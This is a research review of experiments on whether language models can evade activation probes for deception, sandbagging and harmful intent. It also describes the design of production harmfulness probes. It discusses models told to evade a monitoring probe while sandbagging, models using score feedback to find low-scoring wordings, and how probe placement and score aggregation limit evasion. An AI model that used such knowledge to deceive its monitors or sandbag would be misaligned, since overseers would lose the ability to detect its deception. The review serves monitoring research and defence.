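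The evasion instruction shows whether the models can evade the probe only if they tried to follow it. The researchers checked whether the models decided to sandbag, but they don't report whether the models' hidden reasoning addressed the request about the probe. These two models may not always have tried. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* asked models to repeat a fixed sentence while moving a score, and used another language model to judge whether they were willing to do the task. The judge rated Qwen3-14B willing in 79% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 77%, compared with 98% for Gemma 4 31B. Both Qwen models were still willing in most cases, so unwillingness alone probably doesn't explain why the probe's accuracy didn't fall.

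None of the three additions covers the scenario that worried the fellowship researchers most, in which a model that knows about the monitor prompts itself to think of the opposite of what the probe detects. The additions either tell the model about deception or ask for less of it, and models are much better at raising a signal than at lowering one.

### Hiding a lie from the user

Nyoma had Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) play a bluffing game. The model knew the answer to a simple question and, to win, had to make the user believe a lie that it made up itself. In the control condition, it told the truth to help a teammate. Of 35 facts, Nyoma kept those the model knew and chose to lie about, which left 24 for Qwen and 11 for Phi. In another condition, Nyoma also prompted the model to make the lie sound natural so the user would not suspect anything.

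The detector was not a linear probe. It measures how widely the activations spread over different directions. Nyoma stacks the vectors for all the tokens into a matrix and computes its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure the size of the activations along successive directions. The residual rank is the share left over after the eight largest:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σᵢ)

A higher value means that eight directions capture less of what is in the activations. Nyoma averages this value over the layers, then compares two passages about the same fact and labels the one with the higher average as the lie. This method identified the lie for every fact in both models, with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 1.0, even when the models were instructed to hide the lie.

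The residual rank even rose when the model had to hide the lie, but Nyoma cautions that this prompt was longer and that longer texts tend to have a higher residual rank. In a separate test with role-played lies, padding the honest prompts to the same length narrowed the gap in residual rank by about a quarter, though the measure still separated every lie from every honest answer. The hidden-lie test had no such control for length.

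We can learn little from this about evading a probe. The model was trying to convince a reader, and a convincing lie could well take more deceptive planning than a clumsy one. The matrix also seems to include the prompt, since padding the prompt changes the result. The detector may therefore have ranked the two cases correctly from their prompts, one asking the model to mislead someone and the other asking it to help a teammate. If so, nothing in the model's answer could have hidden the difference.

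That leaves two experiments on four models, none with more than 32 billion parameters. Only the fellowship test used a linear deception probe on a model that had been told about it.

### Why control over idle words might not carry over

Both Qwen3 models can strengthen the signal for an idle word on request, but neither lowered its deception score. This may be partly because evasion requires suppressing a signal, which they cannot do with idle words either. In the copying task, telling them not to think about a word mostly cancelled the effect of mentioning it but did not lower the signal any further. A sandbagging model would have to lower a signal that both its system prompt and its own behaviour sustain. No experiment has measured how much of the result this explains, and there are three other explanations.

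**A model may need to represent a deception to carry it out, whereas it can do its task without representing an unrelated word.** If so, it cannot remove the signal the probe detects and still sandbag. This is plausible while the model is working out its wrong answer. But the probe in the sandbagging test read only the visible answer. By then, the model could have settled on the answer in its chain of thought, and writing it out might take little more than copying.

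The probe's training data raise a similar difficulty. The model stated the same true fact whether it was instructed to be honest or deceptive, so the signal that the probe learned can be present without affecting what the model says.

Nyoma computed the average difference between lying and honest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B and subtracted it while the model was lying. The model did not return to the truth in any of eight cases. Adding the difference to honest runs produced no coherent lie in eight attempts. If the model depended on this difference to lie, subtracting it should have restored the truth at least occasionally. However, the test is small, and the model can rebuild in later layers what was removed in an earlier one, because the instruction to lie is still in its context.

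The idea that a model needs the probed signal to lie is therefore still a conjecture, and the little evidence there is counts slightly against its strong form. A proper test would compare a lie that the model has to work out with a prefilled one. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* uses prefilled deceptive answers, but it compares sessions with real scores to sessions with random scores under the same instruction. The effect of the instruction cancels out, so the experiment cannot provide this comparison.

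**Naming a concept in a prompt tends to strengthen the model's representation of it.** The evidence comes from probes for words and topics, not deception. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* used probes trained on 17 categories of concept in Llama-3.1-8B to compare prompts that forbade a concept with prompts that didn't mention it. Forbidding a concept raised the probe's estimate that it was present by up to 0.278 at the last token, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the model avoided the word in its output. The estimate also rose when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it, so a monitored model might react to a notice that never uses the word "deception".

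Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, likewise found that a forbidden concept rebounds immediately after an instruction not to mention it. The rebound grew when a longer or more meaningful text followed the instruction, while repetition helped the model suppress the concept. Mann and colleagues traced the amplification to a few attention heads in the middle layers and found that early layers suppress the word, whereas in the Llama experiment the rise at the last token was greatest in the first few layers and then faded. The fellowship researchers read their probes in the second half of the network, where the fading rise in Llama gives little reason to expect an effect, but amplification in the middle layers could still carry through to later ones.

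If naming deception were the main influence, probe performance should have risen after all three additions in the sandbagging test, since each mentions deception. It rose at seven layers after the evasion instruction but at only three after the remark that deception was irrelevant. One more mention may also matter little when the system prompt already tells the model to deceive. The test did not include an unrelated addition of similar length, which would have separated the effect of naming deception from that of adding text. Naming deception may well have offset some attempt at suppression, but this is conjecture.

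**The probe may measure something other than what the model associates with the word "deception".** A regression found the probe's direction from one particular contrast between two instructions. A model that is told in words to hide deception could suppress that topic and leave the probe's direction unchanged.

There is good evidence that the direction depends on how researchers build the probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instruction pair accounts for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. They conclude that such pairs capture deceptive intent rather than content-specific patterns. If so, a model that avoids the subject of deception would still have the intent, and the probe would still detect it.

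The direction could also track the prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that when a model answers truthfully throughout a truth probe's training data, the true answer is always also the answer the task prescribes, so the data cannot determine which of the two the probe has learned. The fellowship's training set has a similar problem, because an instruction to be deceptive is present in exactly the cases where the model is supposed to have a deceptive intent. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that probes trained on simple contrasts of this kind partly respond to scenarios that are about deception, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone.

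In the sandbagging test, the system prompt instructs the model to deceive. If the probe responds to that instruction, its score would stay high as long as the model attended to the instruction, and an added sentence about deception could raise it slightly. This explanation would fit the results at least as well as the explanation that the model can't hide its intent. It would also make the results less reassuring, because a model that deceives on its own initiative has no such instruction in its context.

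Nobody has tested the mismatch directly, though the tools exist. Lindsey's method could be used to find a direction for the word "deception" in the model's activations. The mismatch would show up if the evasion instruction lowered the signal along that direction but left the probe's score unchanged. If neither changed, the model would be failing to suppress even the topic of deception.

Another approach is to remove the order from the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a model that lies when it denies having a hidden goal with one that honestly denies having the same goal. Without the chain of thought, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, but a small transformer probe still separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The lying model acquired its goal in training, so the probe cannot rely on an order in the prompt.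 Giving that model the same notice about the probe and the same instruction to evade it would show whether the model can weaken a signal that comes from its own beliefs.

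## Does it help a model to see the probe's score?

Seeing the probe's score lets a model check whether its attempts to lower the score are working, but so far this has helped very little. In one test, none of the eight models lowered its score as instructed when averaged over six monitors, and one raised it slightly. Some models that write their own sentences can move other scores a lot, but they seem to do so at least partly by learning which sentences score well, which requires no control over their activations.

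### Neurofeedback in people and animals

The method of showing a model the probe's score comes from neuroscience. *Closed-loop brain training* (Sitaram, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes neurofeedback as giving people live feedback on their own neural activity so that they can learn to regulate it. *Experiencing your brain* describes a version in which a computer measures the strength of one of the brain's electrical rhythms and displays it as a bar. The participant tries to move the bar up or down to a set level and is rewarded for reaching it.

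Such control can be very precise. According to *Closed-loop fMRI at the mesoscopic scale of columns and layers*, Fetz showed in 1969 that monkeys could learn to control the activity of individual neurons, and later studies found similar control in people. But feedback doesn't work for every signal. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, participants tried and failed to suppress the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that precedes a voluntary movement. The researchers suggest that it is an involuntary part of voluntary movement. Similarly, feedback would not help a model evade a probe if the model can't deceive without producing the signal that the probe detects.

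Human training also has the advantage of typically taking hours or days, which is long enough for lasting changes in the connections between neurons. The weights of the models below stay fixed, so anything they learn from the scores has to come from the conversation.

### Learning from labelled sentences

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback to language models. They used short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour from a dataset called ETHICS. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression on 600 of these sentences to tell the two kinds apart, which gave them a direction w for morality. To label another sentence, they averaged its activations over all tokens, projected the average h̄ onto w, and compared the result with the median θ:

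label = 1 if w · h̄ > θ, otherwise 0

The model saw up to 256 sentences with their labels and then an instruction to imitate one of the labels in its next reply. The experimenters told the model that the labels reflected its internal activity, but not that they related to morality. In the explicit version, the model wrote the reply itself. In the implicit version, the experimenters prefilled the reply with a random sentence from the dataset, so the model could change only its activations.

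Ji-An and colleagues measured control with Cohen's d, the difference between a model's average score when imitating label 1 and its average when imitating label 0, divided by the standard deviation. They tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Control was clear when the models wrote their own sentences, and it grew with the number of examples. It was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers. With prefilled sentences, control was much weaker and close to zero in the early layers, but it didn't disappear.

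The models also controlled some directions better than others. Besides the morality direction, Ji-An and colleagues tested principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The morality direction was the easiest to control, followed by the components with the most variation. For components ranked 128th or lower, an instruction aimed at one component moved that component less than the others on average. Ji-An and colleagues estimate that the controllable part of the activations has between 32 and 128 dimensions, out of thousands. They recommend that monitors read directions that models control poorly. That recommendation may be hard to follow for deception, because a deception probe needs a direction with a clear meaning, and such directions were easier to control.

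They conclude that examples in the context can change activations substantially and might make a safety detector misclassify them. They also expect evasion in practice to resemble the explicit task more than the implicit one, because a real model can choose among many wordings for its reply.

### The objection from pattern matching

In *In-Context Neurofeedback* (September 2026), Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues objected that a model could succeed at this task without access to its activations. If sentences about helping people are labeled 1 and sentences about cheating are labeled 0, anyone who reads them can guess what to write next, and the new sentence will produce the activations normal for its content. To rule this out, they require privileged access, which means that an observer who sees only the text can't work out what the score measures, while the model could in principle find out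 from its internal states.

Prefilling the reply does not fully answer the objection. The model may already have prepared to write a sentence that fits the label, and traces of this preparation may remain in its activations while it processes the substituted text. That could explain the implicit result. It would also make the result less relevant to evasion, since the plan and the text differ only because the experimenters replaced the reply, and a model that writes its own lie has to prepare that lie.

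Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to predict the label of a new sentence, but they could also succeed at this by pattern matching. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested that explanation by changing a model's internal state directly and checking whether the label it reported changed. It found a causal link, so the reports do not depend on surface patterns alone. But a model might be able to report its internal state without being able to change it.

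Aoki and colleagues removed the examples in their own test of control. They based it on decoded neurofeedback, in which a classifier turns a person's brain activity into a number, displayed as a circle. The person tries to make the circle bigger without knowing what it represents. In their test, the model had to repeat the same given sentence for 50 turns while trying to maximise a score between 0 and 100. The score came from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. It increased with the probe's output in some sessions, decreased with it in others, and was random in the rest. If the model can control its activations, the probe's output should end higher in the first type of session than in the second.

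They compared these two conditions in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at five depths and on three datasets. After each turn, they also asked the model whether the sentence was, for example, positive or negative. This gave 120 comparisons, 60 about the probe and 60 about the model's own judgement. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 comparisons, 24 of them about the probe. All effects were smaller than half a standard deviation.

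Significant results were also more common for sentiment (24 of 40 comparisons) than for truth (8 of 40), and for Qwen3-8B (19 of 30) than for Qwen3-32B (6 of 30). The tests were one-sided, so a p-value near 1 means the output moved opposite to the expected direction. In at least 11 of the 60 comparisons about the probe, the p-value is above 0.99, so the output moved in the wrong direction about as clearly as it moved in the right one in other comparisons. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models don't show reliable control.

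Still, 45 significant results are far too many to be chance alone. Something about the scores affected the activations, but the model may not have been trying to follow the instruction. A run of high scores resembles praise and a run of low ones resembles criticism, and either might shift a sentiment probe's output. A positive output leads to high scores when the score rewards positivity and low scores when it rewards negativity, so the output could rise in the first case and fall in the second, which would look like control. This is only a guess, but it would fit the concentration of significant results in sentiment.

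Aoki and colleagues also repeated the experiment after telling the models that the score came from a trained probe on their activations. The number of significant results fell from 45 to 38, and the largest effect on the probe's output was a quarter of a standard deviation. So not knowing the source of the score doesn't explain the models' difficulty, although the prompt still didn't identify the concept the probe measured.

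### Separating control from drift

Fixing the sentence removed most of the effect, but this alone does not show that pattern matching produced the earlier results. In October 2026, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, by Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, addressed this with four experiments. Two use scores mostly unrelated to safety, and two use safety monitors. In each session, the prompt asks the model to make its score as high or as low as possible, and the user reports a score after every reply.

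Comparing the first and last scores would be misleading. When the models repeated the same sentence to the monitors, the sentence's score drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the scores they were shown were real or random. Since the sentence didn't change, the drift must come from the growing conversation around it. A monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore start or stop flagging the same sentence even if the model did nothing to influence it. Drift also makes the task harder for the model, because the effect of its own changes is hard to separate from the drift.

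To remove the drift, Baldelli and colleagues matched each real session with one or more control sessions. These had the same instruction and sentence, but the displayed scores were random numbers from 0 to 100. The experimenters still recorded the true score in the background. The effect of real feedback is the true score in the real session minus the true score in the control session. They then compared this effect under the two instructions:

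objective difference = (real − control when maximising) − (real − control when minimising)

Suppose a monitor gives these scores to the same deceptive sentence:

| Instruction and displayed scores | True score at turn 1 | True score at turn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise, real | 52 | 83 |
| Maximise, random | 52 | 80 |
| Minimise, real | 50 | 79 |
| Minimise, random | 50 | 78 |

The score rises by 28 points in both control sessions. In the real sessions, it rises by 31 points under the instruction to maximise and 29 under the instruction to minimise. The real sessions alone would therefore exaggerate both the model's ability to raise its score and how badly its attempts to lower it backfire. Real feedback adds only 3 points and 1 point respectively, so the objective difference is 2. The model responded to the scores somewhat differently under the two instructions, in the expected direction.

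A positive objective difference does not necessarily threaten a monitor. In the example, the model instructed to minimise its score ended up 1 point higher with real feedback than without it, whereas evasion would require real feedback to lower the score. The objective difference also captures only the effect of seeing real scores and leaves out any effect of the instruction alone.

Random scores are an imperfect control because they jump around from turn to turn, while real scores change more smoothly. A model told to maximise the score might react to these jumps differently from one told to minimise it, and the difference measured between the two objectives would then be wrong. Baldelli and colleagues considered showing the model scores from another sentence in each session, but the choice of sentence would have been arbitrary. They decided to trust only effects that are large, last for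 many turns and remain after averaging over different scores or monitors.

### When models choose their own sentences

In the first experiment, the models wrote a new sentence of 10 to 20 words on each of 20 turns. The experiment used 42 scores, most designed to be hard to guess from the text. For example, some measured how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next, and others used the part of the activations that a separate language model could not predict from the words. Six were ordinary probes for sentiment, morality or truth. Baldelli and colleagues scaled every score so that the lowest and highest 1% of a reference set of sentences were 100 points apart.

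One session shows how hard the score can be for a model to interpret. Qwen3.5-27B was trying to get a high score, and the opening sentence, about subcontractors, scored 61. The model then wrote about an ancient library full of secrets and scored 78, but its next sentence, about a mysterious artefact that whispered ancient secrets, scored 21.

Some models learned what to write to move the probe's score. By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B's scores were 24 points further in the requested direction than in the control sessions, and Qwen3.5-27B's were 11 points further. The scores of GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B differed from the control sessions by no more than a point.

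To test whether access to its own activations helped a model, the experimenters had each of the five models write for each of the others. The writer saw scores computed from the activations of another model, the subject, as the subject processed the writer's sentences. If models can use private knowledge of their own activations, they should do better when writing for themselves than an equally skilled model would when writing for them.

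Some writers are better than others, and some subjects' scores are easier to move. The comparison accounts for both by fitting a simple sum to the 20 pairs in which the writer and the subject are different models:

effect ≈ average + skill of the writer + ease of moving the subject's scores

Suppose the average effect is 5 points, a model's skill as a writer adds 12, and the ease of moving its scores adds 3. We would then expect the model to move its own scores by 20 points, and a significantly larger effect would suggest that it is using its access to its activations. None of the five models significantly exceeded its prediction. Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by about as much as their own.

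A model could also have controlled its activations by changing how it processed the sentences, regardless of which model wrote them. Its scores would then move for every writer, so comparing writers would not reveal the change. But when Mistral or OLMo wrote the sentences, no model's scores moved, including Gemma's and Qwen's. This suggests that the large effects came at least partly from choosing sentences, as Aoki and colleagues had suspected.

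Under this explanation, a probe can still miss a lie because the model found a wording that scores low, which requires no access to the model's activations. The experiment also suggests that a different model could find such wordings if it saw the scores, so hiding them from only the monitored model would not be enough. However, the writers could change the subject completely, as Qwen did when it moved from subcontractors to libraries, while a deceptive model has to choose sentences that still deceive.

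### When the sentence is fixed

In the second experiment, the experimenters prefilled the same sentence at each of 30 turns, so only the activations could change. They used 40 sentences and the same 42 scores, and added five models for a total of ten. The objective difference was within 0.2 points of zero for seven of the models, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the two models in the sandbagging test.

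The other three models showed small effects in the requested direction. By the last turn, the objective difference was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B, but only 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. The effect appeared within a few turns and lasted in the two Qwen models, but appeared only near the end in Gemma. Most of the Qwen models' effect was in scores read two thirds of the way through the network, and scores read one third of the way through hardly changed.

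If the scores of the reference sentences follow a bell curve, 100 points on this scale are about 4.65 standard deviations. The largest effect, 1.8 points, is then about 0.08 standard deviations, while the 24 points that Gemma achieved by choosing its sentences are about 1.1. The difference is even greater than these figures suggest, because the 1.8 points are the gap between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it, whereas the 24 points are a shift in one direction.

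The result partly supports both sides. Aoki and colleagues were right that the choice of sentences could explain much of the apparent control, but at least three models seem to have a little control that this can't explain. It is not known how a number in the conversation affects the activations on a fixed sentence.

In half of the conditions, the prompt described how the experimenters computed the score from the activations, but this made little difference. The effect in the two Qwen models was the same with or without the description. Only Gemma seemed to benefit, since its effect at the last turn was visible only with the description.

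### Monitors for deception and other concepts

The remaining two experiments used scores from monitors instead. Baldelli and colleagues trained monitors for six concepts on each of eight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. Each monitor uses learned weights to compute four weighted averages of the activations across the answer's tokens, then applies a linear classifier to those averages. Scores range from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating a stronger flag. They trained each monitor on one dataset and tested it on another from a different source.

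| Monitor | Training data | Test data | AUROC across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | True and false statements | Claims from a fact-checking dataset | 0.79–0.91 |
| Deceptiveness | Honest and deceptive dialogues | Lies and role-playing scenarios | 0.71–0.82 |
| Negative sentiment | Yelp reviews | Film reviews | 0.89–0.96 |
| Negative emotion | Twitter posts | Reddit comments | 0.91–0.95 |
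| Immoral actions | Descriptions of behaviour from ETHICS | Short moral stories | 0.82–0.87 |
| Formal style | News and emails | Blogs and online answers | 0.94–0.97 |

The deceptiveness monitor is the weakest on every model. Monitors like these also rely partly on patterns in the text. A model that repeats a fixed sentence can't change those patterns, so it may be unable to change part of the score, however well it controls its activations.

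Each monitor had between 42 and 138 fixed sentences, all of which it already flagged with a score of at least 40. For truthfulness, the model might have to repeat that a comic-book character had never appeared in a video game. For deceptiveness, each sentence came with a scenario that made it deceptive. In one scenario, a pet-shop salesperson has to sell dogs of a breed with frequent health problems. When a customer asks about the breed's health, the prefilled answer denies any problem.

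In the third experiment, each model repeated the sentence for 20 turns without a chain of thought. Only Qwen3.5-27B had a positive objective difference, of about one point from the sixth turn on. As in the numerical example, its score rose relative to the control sessions whether it was told to raise or lower the score, and rose more when it was told to raise it. So this model didn't lower the monitors' scores on average, and neither did the other seven. Three of those seven (Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B) had a negative objective difference of up to one point, which means real feedback moved the scores the wrong way.

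Differences on single monitors were sometimes larger, but they went in both directions and rarely lasted. Without a chain of thought, the only lasting differences were again in Qwen3.5-27B, where they were positive on the deceptiveness and sentiment monitors. The deceptiveness result is notable, but with 48 combinations of model and monitor, a few lasting differences could arise by chance.

The fourth experiment let the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before each repetition, over ten turns. The monitor scored only the fixed sentence, but the earlier reasoning and scores stayed in the context, so the model could plan and keep track of what it had tried. Reasoning didn't improve the results, and it widened the confidence intervals to several points. Qwen3.5-27B had a positive objective difference of up to 5 points in turns 2 to 5, but a negative one from turn 7 on. Most of the other models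 had negative differences, down to −5 points. The only lasting positive effect was on the truthfulness monitor, also in Qwen3.5-27B.

The reasoning may not always have been about the task. In one session with an undisclosed score, Qwen3.5-27B received 34 while trying to get a low number. It reasoned that its reply had perhaps been partly correct, then returned to the instruction to repeat the sentence exactly. It seems to have treated the score as a grade for its answer, and a model that does this isn't really trying to control its activations. We don't know from one example how common this was.

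### Telling the model what the monitor detects

Telling the model what the monitor detects should prevent that misunderstanding. In half of the monitor sessions, the prompt named the concept, explained what a high score meant and suggested in general terms how the model might change its internal processing. The models did no better with this disclosure and often did worse. In the sessions with disclosure, telling a model to minimise the score often raised it, and most of the negative objective differences come from these sessions. The lasting effects in Qwen3.5-27B all come from sessions without disclosure.

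The sessions with real scores and the control sessions with random scores both name deception. Studies of forbidden words suggest that naming a concept makes a model represent it more strongly, but this would explain the result only if the effect differed between real and random scores. A high score might, for example, draw more attention to the deception when the model knows what the score means. The experiments don't test this, and since the effects are about a point in size without a chain of thought, an imperfection in the random control could also be responsible.

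The more useful finding for an operator is that a model failed to evade the monitor even when it knew what the monitor detects, had a reason to lower the score and saw the result of every attempt.

### A lie that the model did not choose

Baldelli and colleagues see neurofeedback as a way to estimate an upper bound on the threat, because it makes evasion artificially easy. A monitored model would not normally see its exact score after every reply. But in other respects, their monitor experiments make evasion harder than it would be in practice.

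Fixing the sentence stops a model from changing what it writes, which was the method that worked best when models wrote freely. A deceptive model could phrase the same lie in many ways, and if it saw the scores, it could learn which versions tend to score low. The monitor experiments can't detect this kind of evasion. The free-writing experiment allowed it but didn't require the sentences to remain deceptive. So none of the four experiments tests whether a model can use feedback to find a wording that deceives its reader and still scores low.

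Also, the model repeats a falsehood because the prompt tells it to, not to further a goal of its own. In the truthfulness sessions, the instruction to repeat the statement is in plain view, so there is hardly anyone to deceive. The pet-shop scenario gives the model a motive to lie, but the experimenters still wrote the lie. A model lying to further its own goal would have to decide to lie, work out what to say and keep its story consistent, and a probe may detect any of these steps.

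Evasion could be harder or easier for a model that produces its own lie than for one that repeats a prefilled sentence, as in the experiments. It would be harder if the model needs the signal that the probe detects in order to produce the lie, whereas a model repeating a prefilled sentence can think about something else. It would be easier if a model with something at stake tries harder, or if it can plan the lie and how to evade the probe together.

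The experimenters also measured how far the scores of flagged sentences moved, but not how far the scores of honest ones did, so we can't calculate a change in the probe's accuracy, whether as AUROC or as recall at a fixed false-positive rate. A one-point shift would matter little for most thresholds, because few sentences score that close to them. But the drift of tens of points, which the objective difference is designed to remove, could change what a monitor flags far more than any shift the models achieved with the feedback.

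## Do the findings hold for probes of harmful intent?

Apparently no one has published a test of whether a notice or an evasion instruction weakens a probe for harmful requests or harmful intent. The results for deception probes may not carry over, because harmfulness probes often read different text. Many read the activations on the user's request, which later text can't change. But rewording a harmful request can lower its score even if the model does nothing to evade the probe.

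### How developers use harmfulness probes

These probes usually look for harmful intent in the user, as shown by a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Three AI companies have described such probes for their own products, and the probes read different parts of the conversation.

Google DeepMind's probes read only the user's input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained them on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise cyberattack requests. Such requests closely resemble those of people defending computer systems, so false alarms are hard to avoid. One design therefore uses two thresholds. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to a language model for a decision. This cascade can send fewer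 than 10% of requests to the language model and still miss fewer attacks than the language model does alone. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini based on these findings.

Anthropic's probe reads the request and the reply, token by token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built it to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If its score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the final score is

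0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers for two models, Sol and Terra, that run while the model is writing. If the classifiers predict harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has judged it. On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. These figures are for the whole system, so the accuracy of the activation classifiers alone is unknown.

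In the Google and Anthropic designs, an exchange with a low probe score never reaches the second model, so evading the probe would defeat both stages. OpenAI also runs older topic classifiers on the same conversations and passes on anything that any classifier flags, so a low score from the activation classifiers would not by itself stop a conversation from being passed on.

A first stage can use a low threshold, though, because a false alarm there leads only to a second check. If the scores of ordinary exchanges follow a bell curve, a threshold that 5.5% of them exceed is 1.6 standard deviations above their average, and one that 1% exceed is 2.3 above it. If a harmful exchange normally scores 4 standard deviations above that average, its score would have to fall by 2.4 to escape the lower threshold but by only 1.7 to escape the higher one.

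These probes also combine token scores differently from the deception probes in the earlier tests, which average over the whole answer. One method that Kramár and colleagues describe keeps a running average and uses its highest value:

eₜ = 0.5 × (score at token t) + 0.5 × eₜ₋₁

If five consecutive tokens in a 100-token reply score 10 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.5, but the running average peaks at about 9.7. A model that kept its score low on all but those five tokens would probably evade a probe that uses the plain average, but not one that uses the running average. Such brief rises are plausible, since in Gemma 3 27B a suppressed concept reappeared mainly as spikes on single tokens.

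In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that sensitivity to a few tokens also causes false alarms when sensitive terms appear in harmless text. They trained a probe to require consistent evidence from several tokens. Anthropic's probe has a similar safeguard, because its training averages scores over 16 tokens.

### What a later instruction cannot change

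Most language models process text from left to right. In the update rule from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a token's activation at each layer depends on its activation at the layer below and on attention to that token and earlier ones. The first layer starts from the tokens themselves, so at every layer the activation at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t.

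Suppose a conversation has this order:

- tokens 1–20: the system prompt
- tokens 21–30: a harmful request
- tokens 31–40: a note from the user about the probe
- tokens 41–44: formatting that marks the end of the user's message
- tokens 45 onward: the model's reply

| Where the probe reads | Tokens that can affect the reading | Can the note change it? |
|---|---|---|
| End of the harmful request (token 30) | 1–30 | No |
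| End of the user's message (token 40) | 1–40 | Yes |
| Last token before the reply (token 44) | 1–44 | Yes |
| First token of the reply (token 45) | 1–45 | Yes |

The note can affect all four readings if it is moved to the system prompt, the start of the user's message, or an earlier user turn.

A probe that covers the whole message may still be vulnerable to a later note, depending on how it combines the token scores. If each of the ten request tokens scores 6 and each of the ten note tokens scores 0, the note halves the average from 6 to 3, although the request tokens' scores have not changed. The highest score stays at 6. To find small harmful passages in long inputs, Kramár and colleagues propose a probe that takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds up these maxima. Adding text cannot lower a maximum, so no later instruction can reduce the score of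 a request that this probe has already processed.

The limit is most useful against text that the user didn't write and against the model itself. A web page the model opens while working on a request comes too late to affect the probe's reading of that request. So does any plan to evade the probe that the model forms in its chain of thought. A malicious user has more freedom because they can put text before the request or within it. Probes that read the reply, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do, can be affected by everything in the conversation up to that point.

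Even text in the right place may have no effect. To lower the probe's score on the request, the model would have to process the user's words differently while reading them. The copying and neurofeedback tasks measured control over sentences in the model's own reply, so they provide little evidence about whether it can do this.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe for harmful requests may instead detect that the model is about to refuse. If so, text that persuades the model to comply would also lower the probe's score, and the probe would miss the harmful requests that matter most, those the model complies with.

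Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last formatting token before the reply. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but its activations just before the reply resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second.

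To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request asking the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless requests changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly made it produce words of refusal.

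Later work supports the separation in other settings. *HARC* (2026) found it in five model families and extended the two directions to tokens in the reply. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes the two signals as partially distinct over several conversation turns. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, so they are nearly at right angles.

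If the signals are separate, text that stops a model from refusing need not lower a harmfulness score. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal as a detector, which they call Latent Guard. It compares a request with the average harmful and average harmless request:

score = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

The detector classifies a request as harmful if its score, averaged over all layers, is positive. It did well on some requests that had got past the model's refusals. But when requests were reworded to persuade the model, it detected only 42%, 65% and 75% of them in the three models. Zhao and colleagues note that this rewording can make a model represent a harmful request as harmless.

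Rewording alone thus lets a harmful request escape detection, which is prompted evasion in the broad sense. The model doesn't need to control its activations, because it is reading a different request. This kind of evasion therefore doesn't show whether a model can hide a request that it recognises as harmful.

Two newer papers question how much the separate signal adds in practice. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares detectors with the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. For example, if a model refuses 5% of harmless reworded requests, the detector is also allowed to flag 5% of them. The detectors do no better than the refusals in this comparison. When the threshold was instead set on ordinary harmless requests, a probe trained on 2,000 examples per class flagged 72 to 79% of the harmful reworded requests that the model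 had answered. This matches what Zhao and colleagues observed, but part of the apparent advantage probably comes from accepting more false alarms on reworded text.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 647 harmful prompts tested on Gemma-4-31B, and its main results also hold on Qwen3-32B. There is fairly strong evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently, but that doesn't mean a probe will catch the harmful prompts a model fails to refuse. More training data may help probes detect reworded prompts. In the comparison at equal false-alarm rates, persuasive rewording lowered the AUROC of every detector except the probe trained on 2,000 examples per class.

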